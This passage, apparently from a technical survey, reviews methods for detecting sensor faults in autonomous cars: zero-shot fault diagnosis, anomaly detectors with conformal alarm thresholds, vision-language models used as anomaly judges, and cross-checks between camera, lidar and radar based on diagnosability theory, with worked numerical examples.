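| Fault | Covers only part of the image | Stays in the same place | Makes pixels too bright | Recordings |
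|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Glare | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Stuck exposure | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Burned pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the three properties for an image with a bright line. If the monitor treats the properties as independent, burned pixels score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. Mud scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.22, glare 0.13 and stuck exposure 0.06. The monitor correctly reports burned pixels, although the network was never trained on an image of them.

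But the network learned "too bright" from glare and stuck exposure, which look quite different from a thin line. If it gives that property only 0.4, mud scores 0.43 and the new fault scores 0.29. One poorly predicted property is therefore enough to make the classifier label the new fault as a familiar one.

Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Domain Shift via Knowledge Space Sharing*, found that one earlier method rarely recognised plant states when it had only descriptions of them. They described 15 states of the Tennessee Eastman plant (14 faults and normal operation) by 18 properties, such as "occurred at reactor" and "related with valve". The network had recordings of 12 states and only descriptions of the other three, and they repeated the test with five different divisions of the states. The earlier method correctly named 54 to 63 per cent of samples from the recorded states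 but only 0 to 2 per cent of samples from the others.

For a fault without samples, a program produces artificial recordings by taking the features of the most similar recorded fault and replacing those for any property that differs. For burned pixels, it could start with the features of mud and replace the brightness features with those of glare. A separate check then decides whether a new sample fits any of the recorded states. With these additions, accuracy was 50 to 59 per cent on recorded states and 34 to 71 per cent on unrecorded ones, where random guessing would give about 7 per cent.

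These numbers would be too low for a car, but the plant's faults are hard to tell apart even with recordings. In the two divisions where Zhao and colleagues (2023) made the comparison, their method had a harmonic mean of 49 per cent, while five standard classifiers trained on 480 recordings of every state reached between 39 and 67. The descriptions made up for much of the missing data. When the data came from several simulation runs, the method's accuracy on unrecorded states fell from 49 to 37 per cent in one division and from 42 to 36 in the other. One of the five original divisions counted normal operation as an "unseen fault", although normal data are the easiest to collect.

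Zhao, Yue and Zhao (2024), in *Learning to better see the unseen*, added properties to the fault descriptions in three stages, and accuracy on unrecorded faults rose from 66 to 72 per cent. The monitor chose among only the three unrecorded faults, so guessing would have given 33 per cent. Their other test used a real hydraulic rig with four components, each in one of three or four conditions, which gives 144 states. Average accuracy was 76 per cent on recorded states and 58 per cent on unrecorded ones. Since all 144 states combine the same 14 component conditions, this test measures how well the method copes with new combinations more than with new types of fault.

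*S2S-FDD* replaces the fixed table with a language model. It turns a plant's signals into text, which the model uses to diagnose faults without any fault data. Experts can correct the model's reasoning.

### "Unknown" or a name

The two methods help with burned pixels at different times. Before anyone has thought of the fault, only rejection can classify it correctly, and only as "unknown". Li and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because every new fault gets the same label. Once an engineer has described burned pixels, zero-shot diagnosis can identify them the first time they occur, and the car can request a new camera instead of washing the window.

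A fault that nobody has described is a problem for zero-shot diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn that existing methods may assign such a fault to a category they already have. In the table above, a cluster of dead, black pixels has the same properties as mud. A property such as whether the edges follow the pixel grid would separate the two, but somebody would have to think to add it.

The monitor could also mistake two familiar faults that occur together for a third. If a car with mud on its window drives into low sun, the mud covers part of the image and stays in the same place, while the sun makes some pixels too bright. Together, these properties describe burned pixels, so the monitor could confidently report burned pixels instead of the two actual faults. To avoid this, it would need a separate set of properties for each fault in the image.

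A monitor could combine the methods by checking a sample against the recorded faults first, then the described ones, and rejecting it as "unknown" if its predicted properties fit neither. The 2023 method checks the recorded faults first but has no final rejection step, so it labels any sample that fits no recorded state as one of the three described states.

### Tests on cameras, lidar and radar

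All the results so far come from industrial machinery and plants, many of them simulated. *Graph Neural Network-Based Semi-Supervised Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Marine Machinery Systems* (2025) extends open-set diagnosis to ships. In *MAGVA*, Fu, Bi and colleagues (2023) proposed a model for detecting known and unknown faults together in autonomous vehicles. The closest work for perception sensors is on related problems.

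*VL-UR* (2025) comes close to naming camera faults from descriptions. It uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to decide how to restore a picture taken in bad weather. CLIP compares the picture with 11 sentences of the form "The image has haze degradation" and picks the closest. Seven of the 11 describe combinations, such as haze with rain. But the system has to pick one of the 11, so it would label a muddy window as some kind of weather. "Zero-shot" also means less here than it does for the chemical plant, because although CLIP wasn't trained for this task, its captioned images very probably included plenty of haze and rain.

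*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four vision-language models can recognise, without task-specific training, the conditions that determine whether an automated car is allowed to drive itself. *ALOOD* (2026) uses CLIP's text representations to detect objects in lidar data that belong to none of the known classes. An unfamiliar object is a fault in the broad sense, but detecting one doesn't show that the same method would detect a misaligned sensor.

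A direct test would be fairly easy to set up with the injection toolkit from Possenti and colleagues, who leave developing and evaluating diagnosis systems to future work. Researchers could train a classifier on most of the 94 routines, withhold the others and measure both rejection and naming. The withheld faults would have to differ in kind from the training faults, since a classifier trained on three sorts of artificial lens damage may do well on the fourth.

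## Anomaly detection trained on normal operation

Researchers can only withhold a fault from a test if they already know about it. Supporters of anomaly detection see this as the weakness of every list of faults, which nobody can complete. Anyone with a working car can record normal driving, however. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports that its project's sensors produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre for each vehicle. An anomaly detector trains on recordings like these and gives each new input a score that rises the more the input differs from them.

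*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for unfamiliar objects. It says a detector should assume nothing about the form road hazards take, because their range is practically unlimited. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) cites Waymo's June 2026 recall of nearly 3,900 robotaxis, which followed more than a dozen incidents in which the cars overlooked signs for closed ramps and drove into freeway construction zones. It argues that each recall fixes one scenario while new ones keep arising on the road.

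*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) follows ISO 21448 in defining normal as whatever the recordings cover adequately, and an anomaly as anything else. Slight dust on the sensor windows is therefore normal if many of the recorded cars had it. A carnival procession is an anomaly even if every sensor works.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If it has trained only on normal driving, it should rebuild an unfamiliar image badly. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the original pixels *x*ᵢ and the rebuilt pixels *x̂*ᵢ:

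*s*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and normal frames score about 0.002. If mud covers 5 per cent of the image and the rebuilt pixels there are off by 0.3, the score rises to about 0.0064, more than three times the normal value. A burned row in an image with 1,000 rows affects only 0.1 per cent of the pixels. Even if those pixels are off by 0.5, the score rises only to about 0.00225, an increase that ordinary differences between streets could easily hide. Fog might even lower the score, because a smooth grey image is easy to rebuild. Genilotti and colleagues warn that autoencoders often rebuild anomalous regions with surprisingly little error, so even the mud might go unnoticed.

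*DeepGuard* (2021) used this score to predict when driving software would behave inconsistently. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports that an earlier autoencoder monitor, SelfOracle, produced signals up to about six seconds before a simulated car misbehaved. The paper cautions that the injected conditions worsened steadily along the test tracks, which may have made early prediction easier. A sudden failure, such as a stone cracking a lens, would give no gradual warning.

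Aslam and colleagues installed a monitor based on autoencoders and a related type of generative model in a Volkswagen ID.3. When a person lay down in the car's path in a car park, the monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and triggered an emergency stop. After the team retrained the system on the recording, it classified the same scene as normal. The test was qualitative, with no detection or false alarm rates.

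Retraining an anomaly detector on recordings it has flagged is risky when the anomaly is in the sensor. If engineers added every flagged recording to the normal data, the detector would learn to treat mud on the sensor as normal after the first muddy week. Somebody first has to separate recordings of new scenes from those made by faulty sensors.

### Density models

A density model estimates how often normal operation produces inputs like the current one. It usually works on a list of features *z* from a neural network instead of on raw pixels. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested two common forms. The simpler one, a Gaussian mixture, describes normal data as *K* bell-shaped clusters with weights *π*ₖ, centres *μ*ₖ and covariances *Σ*ₖ:

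*p*(*z*) = Σₖ *π*ₖ N(*z*; *μ*ₖ, *Σ*ₖ)

The anomaly score, −log *p*(*z*), can detect unusual combinations of ordinary properties. For example, dark images are common at night, and images without lit headlights are common by day, but a dark image without lit headlights lies between the two clusters and gets a low density. The score would therefore probably detect a camera whose exposure is stuck too low at noon. It would probably miss a camera that a knock has turned by one degree, because the image is still an ordinary picture of a slightly different part of the street.

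The other form, a normalizing flow, is a network that learns an invertible function *g*, which turns the complicated distribution of normal features into a standard bell curve:

*p*(*z*) = N(*g*(*z*); 0, *I*) · |det *J*(*z*)|

*J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g*, and its determinant corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *z*. If a single feature has normal values centred on 5 with a spread of 2, the flow should learn *g*(*z*) = (*z* − 5)/2, which has a derivative of 0.5. An input at 5 then has a density of 0.399 × 0.5, or 0.20, and a score of 1.6. An input at 11 has a density of 0.0022 and a score of 6.1.

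### When unfamiliar images look more likely

A well-known weakness of density models is that they can give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than images like those they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several types, including flows, on small photographs of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses, and found that the models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly with data that are "simpler" than the training data. This is a problem for a camera monitor because many faults simplify the image. Fog removes detail, and a completely covered lens produces an even grey.

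Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that the inputs with the highest density may be quite unlike typical ones. Suppose an image has 768 independent features, each following a standard normal distribution, and its anomaly score is its negative log-density. The density is highest where all the features are exactly zero, and the score there is about 706. But samples are almost never close to that point, because small deviations in 768 features add up. They lie about 27.7 units away, and their scores are around 1,090, give or take 20. An image with a score of 706 would therefore be extremely unusual, yet a detector that flags only high scores would accept it as normal.

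They therefore propose raising an alarm if |*s*(*x*) − *s̄*| exceeds a threshold, where *s̄* is the average score of normal data. This test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from 2018. It would still accept an unfamiliar input with an average score, for instance if one fault raises the score and another lowers it.

Another response is to model better features. Keser and colleagues took features from large networks already trained on huge, varied image collections. They fitted the density models to Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and added clear-weather images from a second dataset for the tests in real bad weather. The table shows their results with Grounding DINO, a network trained to find objects from text descriptions. Each number is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepted as normal when its threshold was set to accept 95 per cent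 of the normal images.

| Unfamiliar images | Gaussian mixture | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road | 32 | 16 |
| Objects inserted by an image generator | 58 | 2 |
| Synthetic fog, thin | 79 | 36 |
| Synthetic fog, dense | 17 | 0 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 26 | 5 |
| Real fog | 16 | 8 |
| Real night scenes | 10 | 2 |
| Real rain | 60 | 35 |
| Real snow | 24 | 4 |

The flow detected all the dense fog, so the bias towards simple images did not visibly impair detection with these features. It also detected nearly all images with synthetic raindrops on the lens, but accepted as normal 35 per cent of the images of real rain, which had no drops on the lens. Keser and colleagues suggest that such networks may react more strongly to disturbances at the camera than to subtle changes in the surroundings. That would be useful in a fault monitor, but the flare and raindrops in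 these tests were both artificial.

They also checked whether the score was related to perception errors. Networks trained on Cityscapes labelled the pixels of images from Indian roads, and the monitor then discarded the least familiar images. Keeping only the most familiar quarter raised one network's accuracy, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 43.6 to 49.4 per cent. The score is therefore somewhat related to errors, but a car can't discard three-quarters of its images while driving.

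### Distance in feature space

The Mahalanobis distance, which open-set classifiers measure from the centre of each known class, also works with normal data alone. PaDiM, one of the eight methods that Genilotti and colleagues compared, divides the image into patches and learns a centre *μ*ᵤ and a covariance *Σ*ᵤ for each position *u*. The score of the whole image is the largest Mahalanobis distance *d*ᵤ at any position:

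*s*(*x*) = maxᵤ *d*ᵤ(*z*ᵤ)

PatchCore instead stores the features of many normal patches in a memory *M* and measures the distance to the nearest one, wherever in the image it came from. In its basic form, the score is:

*s*(*x*) = maxᵤ min ‖*z*ᵤ − *m*‖, over all *m* in *M*

Taking the maximum helps with small faults. A burned row of pixels hardly changes an average over the image, but it may greatly change the patches it crosses. The two methods differ when ordinary things appear in the wrong place. If a knock tilts the camera upwards, sky fills the part of the image where the road should be. PaDiM would probably detect this, whereas PatchCore would find a close match for every patch of sky. Both would miss a frozen camera that repeats a good frame.

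Genilotti and colleagues tested the methods on 1,850 simulated camera frames from ten road scenes, about 15 per cent of which contained an object that didn't belong on the road. They trained the detectors only on normal frames. With a mid-sized feature network, PaDiM and PatchCore both reached an AUROC of 0.99, and FastFlow, a normalizing flow, reached 1.00 after rounding. The weakest method, SuperSimpleNet, got 0.58. F1 scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.97, but these scores used the threshold that gave the best result on the test set, which can't be chosen that way on the road. The ten simulated scenes also contain far less normal variety than a week of driving.

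The choice of features can matter more than the distance rule. Keser and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour detector on features from a network trained to label Cityscapes images. Its AUROC was 0.68 for real road hazards and only 0.42 for raindrops on the lens, which means it rated an image with raindrops as more normal than a clean one more often than not. With features from CLIP, averaging the similarity to all training images gave 0.94 for the road hazards, the same as a Gaussian mixture. Grounding DINO's features required the more complex model, because average similarity gave only 0.60 on the artificially inserted objects, while the flow gave 0.99.

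A high AUROC can also come from how researchers assembled the test. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a detector called FCDD on clean roads from one dataset and damaged roads from another. It separated the two almost perfectly, but they attribute this to the datasets' different cameras and locations.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

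An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. On familiar inputs they should give similar answers because the training data determine the answer. On unfamiliar inputs they have more freedom to differ. For *M* networks with outputs *y*ₘ and mean *ȳ*, a common score is the variance:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ (*y*ₘ(*x*) − *ȳ*(*x*))²

Suppose five networks estimate the distance to the broken-down van. On a clear day they give 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51 metres, a variance of 0.4. With low sun shining into the camera they give 31, 44, 50, 58 and 67. The mean is still 50 metres, but the variance is 150. The variance depends on how hard the distance is to estimate, so it can stay low when there is a carnival float at the roadside that doesn't affect the estimate.

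An ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake. If mud hides the van completely, all five networks may report an empty road. If the lidar has rotated on its mount, all five lidar networks receive the same sharp but rotated point cloud and would put the van in the same wrong place. Five networks also need about five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one network several times and switches off a different random part of it each time.

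### Choosing the threshold

A reconstruction error of 0.0064 or a variance of 150 means little by itself. Conformal calibration turns such a score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of *n* normal frames that the detector did not train on:

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration frames score at least as high as the new frame, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a chosen level *α*. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the general formula for scores where low values are extreme, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to outliers.

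If the new frame is normal and exchangeable with the calibration frames, meaning that the order of the frames carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. The chance of a p-value at or below *α* is therefore at most *α*. Conformal calibration limits false alarms in this way for any score, even a useless one, but it does not limit how many faults the detector misses. With random numbers as scores, a detector would meet the same false alarm limit, but at *α* = 0.001 it would flag only about one faulty frame in 1,000.

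Even a strict level causes frequent false alarms on the road. A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.001 per frame means 36 false alarms an hour. The threshold that Keser and colleagues used, which rejects 5 per cent of normal images, would give 1,800. For one false alarm in ten hours of driving, *α* would have to be 1/360,000. With *n* calibration frames, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the engineers would need at least 359,999 frames.

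Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration frames and *α* = 0.001, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score is above all 999. If those frames happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold is too low. For about one calibration set in 20, the true false alarm rate is above 0.003, or more than 108 false alarms an hour. Bates and colleagues derive adjusted p-values that give a stronger guarantee for the particular calibration set in use.

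Consecutive frames cause a more serious problem because they are far from independent. At 10 frames a second, 999 consecutive frames cover about 100 seconds of perhaps one street. They provide much less information than 999 independent observations would, and frames from another street are not exchangeable with them.

The dependence also makes false alarms come in runs, since a harmless but odd billboard may stay in view for three seconds and trigger 30 of them. Waiting for several alarms in a row therefore helps much less than it would if frames were independent. With independent frames, the probability of three successive false alarms would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. If each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of continuing in the next frame, the probability is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.00081, so an hour of driving would still contain about 29 such triples.

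One remedy is to set the alarm threshold using whole drives instead of individual frames. Engineers can take the highest score from each of 99 normal drives and raise an alarm when a score in a new drive exceeds all of them. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 per cent per drive, however strongly the frames within a drive depend on one another, provided the new drive is exchangeable with the other 99. The first drive in snow does not meet this condition if the 99 drives were all recorded in summer.

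### Vision-language models as judges of the unusual

The four scores measure statistical rarity, which may have little to do with danger. Nguyen and colleagues built a test around scenes in which all the movement is ordinary but the relationships between people indicate danger, such as a child running away from a parent. Most clips came from a simulator. None of 11 existing detectors scored above an AUROC of 0.572. Two that measured distance from normal features scored below 0.38, worse than guessing, because the dangerous scenes contained ordinary movements.

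Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, don't need normal recordings from the particular car, because they have already learned what streets usually look like from enormous amounts of general data. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, asked more than 30 of them whether real driving scenes were anomalous. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 85 per cent of the time but caught only 70 per cent of the anomalies and took 25 seconds per image.

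Results improved when the model had to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before giving a verdict. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier and faster model, this and automatic prompt tuning together raised recall from 62 to 90 per cent and accuracy from 73 to 88 per cent. However, the same model had drafted the labels, which two people then reviewed and corrected, so the comparison may favour it. After training on the labelled scenes, a small open model answered in 0.08 seconds with 94 per cent accuracy. But because it learned from labelled anomalies, it may miss types it hasn't seen.

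Runwal and colleagues wanted a model fast enough for use in a moving car. They tested Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model specialised for robotics, on short stretches of video from a British hazard perception test. It took about half a second to judge each one. It detected 51 of 66 hazards but also raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal cases. At two judgements a second, that rate would mean about 3,400 false alarms an hour.

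Compressing the model to save time can make it miss most hazards. A version that stores each weight in four bits did slightly better on still images than an eight-bit version but caught only 7 of the 66 hazards on video. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the system meets their goal of at least 80 per cent precision, but they base this on still images, where precision was 82.8 per cent. On video it was 38 per cent. Since 79 per cent of the still images showed damaged roads, a program that always raised an alarm would have had 79 per cent precision on them.

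Small models may also answer yes whatever the frame shows. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a four-billion-parameter model whether there was anything dangerous or unusual in a frame, it answered yes for all 220 anomalous frames and all 80 normal ones. Averaged over four kinds of question, it flagged 68 per cent of the anomalous frames and 76 per cent of the normal ones.

An unusual scene, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard, may not need a reaction. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that checks whether the car's action suits the scene. A model processes each clip except its last 2.5 seconds and outputs what the car should do, and the monitor compares this with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor's accuracy was 83.0 per cent, compared with 74.5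 per cent when the model judged the full video in one step. Recall rose from 54 to 77 per cent, but false alarms also rose, from 7 to 12 per cent of the normal clips.

A variant of the monitor with a hand-picked cut-off for each clip caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, the more dangerous error. It took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, far too long to stop a car in time.

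All four studies concern strange scenes more than damaged sensors. Brusnicki and colleagues come closest to sensor damage with a weather and lighting category, which they describe as the hardest for their models. A vision-language model could probably recognise mud on a camera window if the prompt mentioned it, but it couldn't detect the van behind the mud or tell from the camera image that the lidar is crooked.

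### One score or several

A single anomaly score doesn't indicate how many faults are present. A score of 8 might come from thick mud, or from thin mud and a cracked lens together. Two simultaneous departures from normal can be easier to detect than one. Keser and colleagues tested images with both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar surroundings, and most of their detectors flagged almost all of them as abnormal. But each image received only one score, which couldn't show that two things had changed.

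Scoring each sensor separately provides part of the missing information. If the camera's p-value is 0.001, the lidar's is 0.40 and the radar's is 0.62, the camera is the sensor to check. If the camera and the lidar both have low p-values, at least two sensors are receiving unusual data, although one snowstorm could be responsible for both. Each extra score also adds false alarms. Three scores with a level of 0.001 each can produce up to 108 false alarms an hour. To stay at 36, the monitor would have to use a third of that level for each score.

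The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends monitoring the data flow, the model and the model's outputs as well as the sensor data. A check on the data flow could catch the frozen camera by detecting that successive frames are identical.

A map of anomaly scores across the image can also separate faults within one camera, since mud in one corner and a crack in another would appear as two patches. This requires a method that locates anomalies well, and a method that is good at identifying anomalous images may not locate the anomalies accurately. In a comparison by Genilotti and colleagues, PatchCore was almost perfect at identifying frames with an unfamiliar object, but its maps of the object's location were among the weakest.

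None of these additions would detect the turned lidar, because detecting it requires a monitor that compares where the lidar and the camera place the same van.

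## Cross-checks between sensors and modules

Cross-checks look for contradictions between outputs. For example, a lidar that has been knocked out of alignment still produces an ordinary point cloud, but at 150 metres it puts the broken-down van 2.6 metres from where the radar puts it. Supporters of cross-checks argue that a wrong output tends to disagree with other outputs, whatever made it wrong. Comparing lidar with radar can detect the effects of a misaligned lidar, angles corrupted by a firmware update, or false points injected by another car's laser, even if nobody has recorded these faults before. A carnival procession would set off an anomaly detector, but it does not set off a cross-check as long as the sensors agree about where it is.

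A cross-check works only if at least two modules report on the same thing and don't make the same mistake about it. Usually only the camera can read the colour of a traffic light, so no other sensor can contradict it. A contradiction also doesn't show which output is wrong, and most of the research is about how to work that out.

### Processors, circuits and perception modules

In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien studied how a computer with several processors could find the faulty ones from tests that the processors run on each other. This is difficult because a faulty processor may also report a wrong test result. They introduced diagnosability, the largest number of simultaneous faults that a set of tests always identifies correctly.

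De Kleer and Williams (1987) used a model of how a system should behave to look for the smallest set of faulty components that explains the measurements. Suppose two amplifiers in a row should each double their input, and the input is 1 volt. The model predicts 4 volts at the end, but the meter shows 6, so at least one amplifier is faulty. If the voltage between them is 3, a fault in the first amplifier alone explains both readings, because the second correctly doubled its input.

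A perception system has no model that predicts its camera's output, since that would require knowing what is on the street. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) therefore extends the theory of diagnosing faulty processors to modules that produce different kinds of output at different rates. Antonante and colleagues later added unreliable tests and learned monitors. They look only at each module's outputs.

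### Tests and their scopes

A diagnostic test returns pass or fail, and its scope is the set of failure modes it checks. For example, a test that compares the camera's and the lidar's obstacle counts has camera misdetection and lidar misdetection in its scope. The results of all the tests form a vector *z*, which Antonante and colleagues call the syndrome. The monitor has to infer the fault state vector *f* from the syndrome.

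The diagnostic graph records which failure modes are in each test's scope. It also contains relations that engineers know in advance, such as that a module must have failed if its output contains an error, or that two failure modes cannot occur together. A test's scope can be a single failure mode. For example, an anomaly detector with a threshold can be included in the graph as a test for out-of-distribution inputs to one module.

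Apollo's four lists of obstacles make six pairs, and Antonante and colleagues run three tests on each pair, 18 in total. The tests cover the area that both sensors can see, up to 5 metres from a drivable lane.

- The misdetection test fails if the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles.
- The misposition test matches each obstacle to its nearest counterpart and fails if any matched pair is at least 2.5 metres apart.
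- The misclassification test fails if a matched pair has two different classes.

These tests are simple and miss some errors. If the camera fails to detect the van but reports a pedestrian who isn't there, its obstacle count is still right, so the misdetection test passes.

### How far to trust a pass

If the lidar and radar report the same obstacle ahead and the camera reports none, the camera–lidar and camera–radar comparisons fail and the lidar–radar comparison passes. The explanation that requires the fewest sensor faults is that the camera missed the obstacle. But the same results would occur if the lane were empty and the lidar and radar had both reported an obstacle that wasn't there, perhaps because of an overhead sign beyond a dip in the road.

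Whether the monitor can rule out the ghost depends on what passing a test implies. Antonante and colleagues define three models of a test. The table shows each model for a test with two failure modes in its scope, and the last column lists the combinations of faulty sensors that fit the example.

| Model | No fault | One fault | Both faults | Faulty sensors that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Pass | Fail | Fail | Camera |
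| Weak-OR | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail | Camera; lidar and radar; all three |
| Weaker-OR | Pass | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Camera; any two; all three |

The Weak-OR formula in the 2022 text by Antonante and colleagues reverses pass and fail, and the 2023 version corrects this.

An OR test is hard to build because two classifiers trained on similar data may both misclassify a cyclist as a pedestrian. Weak-OR allows for such matching errors but assumes that a single error always makes the test fail. The misdetection test above violates this assumption because it passed wrongly with only one faulty camera, so only Weaker-OR describes it correctly. Under that model, a failed test means that something in its scope is wrong, but a passed test doesn't rule out any combination of faults.

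### Diagnosability

A system is *κ*-diagnosable if the test results always determine which failure modes are active, provided that no more than *κ* of them are. This requires that no two different sets of up to *κ* faults can produce the same results. For Weak-OR tests that each compare two failure modes, three conditions together are sufficient, where *N* is the number of failure modes:

- *κ* is at most (*N* − 1)/2.
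- Every failure mode is in the scope of at least *κ* tests.
- For every whole number *q* from 0 to *κ* − 1, any group of *N* − 2*κ* + *q* failure modes shares tests with more than *q* modes outside the group.

With camera, lidar and radar, *N* is 3 and *κ* is 1. Identifying any two simultaneous faults would take at least five comparable outputs, because with four, two wrong outputs that agree look the same as two right ones. Even with OR tests, any two faults among the three sensors make all three comparisons fail, so the results show that at least two sensors are wrong but not which ones. A localisation system used as an example in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* was also only 1-diagnosable.

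Antonante and colleagues calculate that Apollo's 18 tests can identify up to 5 active failure modes if the tests behave like OR tests, up to 3 if they behave like Weak-OR tests, and none if they behave like Weaker-OR tests. Beyond these limits, a monitor may still be right, but it is not guaranteed to be.

The limits cover fewer faulty modules than they might suggest, because they count entries in the state vector. A missed van sets two entries, so errors in two modules set at least four. The limit of 3 therefore covers only one faulty module, and the limit of 5 covers two. Weak-OR can't do better because different failures can produce the same pattern of agreement. If the camera and lidar both miss the van, their lists agree with each other, and the radar's list agrees with the fused list. The same pattern appears if the camera and lidar are right and the other two lists contain a ghost.

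The car with the muddy camera and the turned lidar therefore falls outside the Weak-OR guarantee. It also shows how one fault can disable the test for another. At 150 metres, the comparison between the camera's and the lidar's positions should fail, but it passes because the camera doesn't detect the van and there is no pair of positions to compare. If the camera's window were clean, two position comparisons would fail, and a fault in the lidar alone would explain both. Because of the mud, only the lidar–radar comparison fails, and either sensor could be wrong.

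### Finding the smallest explanation

The simplest inference method that Antonante and colleagues propose follows de Kleer and Williams. It switches on as few failure modes as possible while accounting for every failed test:

minimise Σᵢ *f*ᵢ, subject to Σ *f*ᵢ ≥ 1 over the scope of each failed test

A further constraint switches on a module's entry whenever its output has an error. The result is an integer programming problem, which can take very long to solve. With tens or hundreds of failure modes it is quick, and solving it for Apollo's graph took about 3 milliseconds. The method needs no training data, and its answer is correct if the number of active failure modes is within the diagnosability limit.

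Outside the limit, choosing the smallest set of faults assumes that faults are rare and independent. This assumption fails for the car with the muddy camera and crooked lidar if the fusion module follows the lidar and also puts the van in the next lane. The lidar and fusion module then agree on the van's position, and the radar disagrees with both. The smallest explanation is that the camera missed the van and the radar misplaced it, but the radar is the only one of the four modules that is right.

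### Weighing the explanations

Real tests raise false alarms and miss faults, so Antonante and colleagues also model them with probabilities. Let *d*ᵢ be the probability that a test detects failure mode *i* when it is active, and *a*ᵢ the probability that the mode causes a false alarm when it is inactive. The Noisy-OR model then gives the probability of a pass as a product over the modes in the test's scope:

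Pr(pass | *f*) = Πᵢ (1 − *d*ᵢ)^(*f*ᵢ) · (1 − *a*ᵢ)^(1 − *f*ᵢ)

The exponents select one factor for each mode, 1 − *d*ᵢ if it is active and 1 − *a*ᵢ if it isn't. Suppose every *d*ᵢ is 0.9 and every *a*ᵢ is 0.02. A comparison of two healthy sensors passes with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96. With one faulty sensor the probability is 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.098, and with two it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

A factor graph combines these probabilities with what is known in advance:

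*μ*(*f* | *z*) = (1/*Z*) · Πₖ Pr(*z*ₖ | *f*) · Πⱼ *φ*ⱼ(*f*)

The first product runs over the tests. The factors *φ*ⱼ encode prior knowledge, such as how often each module fails, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The monitor reports the vector *f* with the highest probability.

In the example with two failed camera comparisons, suppose each sensor is faulty 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that only the camera is faulty is then 94.5 per cent. The next most likely explanation, at 3.5 per cent, is that nothing is wrong and both failures are false alarms. The smallest-set method excludes this explanation. The probability of a matching pair of errors in the lidar and radar is 0.05 per cent.

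That last number is too low if the two sensors tend to make the same mistake. In the Noisy-OR formula, a second fault always makes a pass less likely (if *d*ᵢ > *a*ᵢ), but two matching errors make a pass more likely. If the lidar and radar agreed in half the cases where both were wrong, the probability of this explanation would be about 2.5 per cent, roughly 50 times higher.

Apollo's graph has 2¹⁶ possible vectors, and checking every one would be slow. Belief propagation avoids this by passing probabilities back and forth along the graph's edges. It finds the best vector if the graph has no loops, and usually finds a good one otherwise. For Apollo it took 0.8 milliseconds.

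The test probabilities come from training on labelled examples, so the factor graph loses part of the advantage that cross-checks have over classifiers. But the labels are easier to produce, because they only record that the camera's list lacked the van, not whether the cause was mud, fog or an unusual van. A simulator produces them automatically by comparing each list with the true scene. For real driving, Antonante and colleagues suggest labelling recordings afterwards with a slower perception system that can also use later frames.

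They also trained graph neural networks to predict the active failure modes directly. Every test and every failure mode becomes a node, with edges between all nodes that belong to the same test or relation. A test's node starts with the test's result, and a failure mode's node with its frequency in the training data. In each round, every node *i* updates its list of numbers *e*ᵢ using those of its neighbours:

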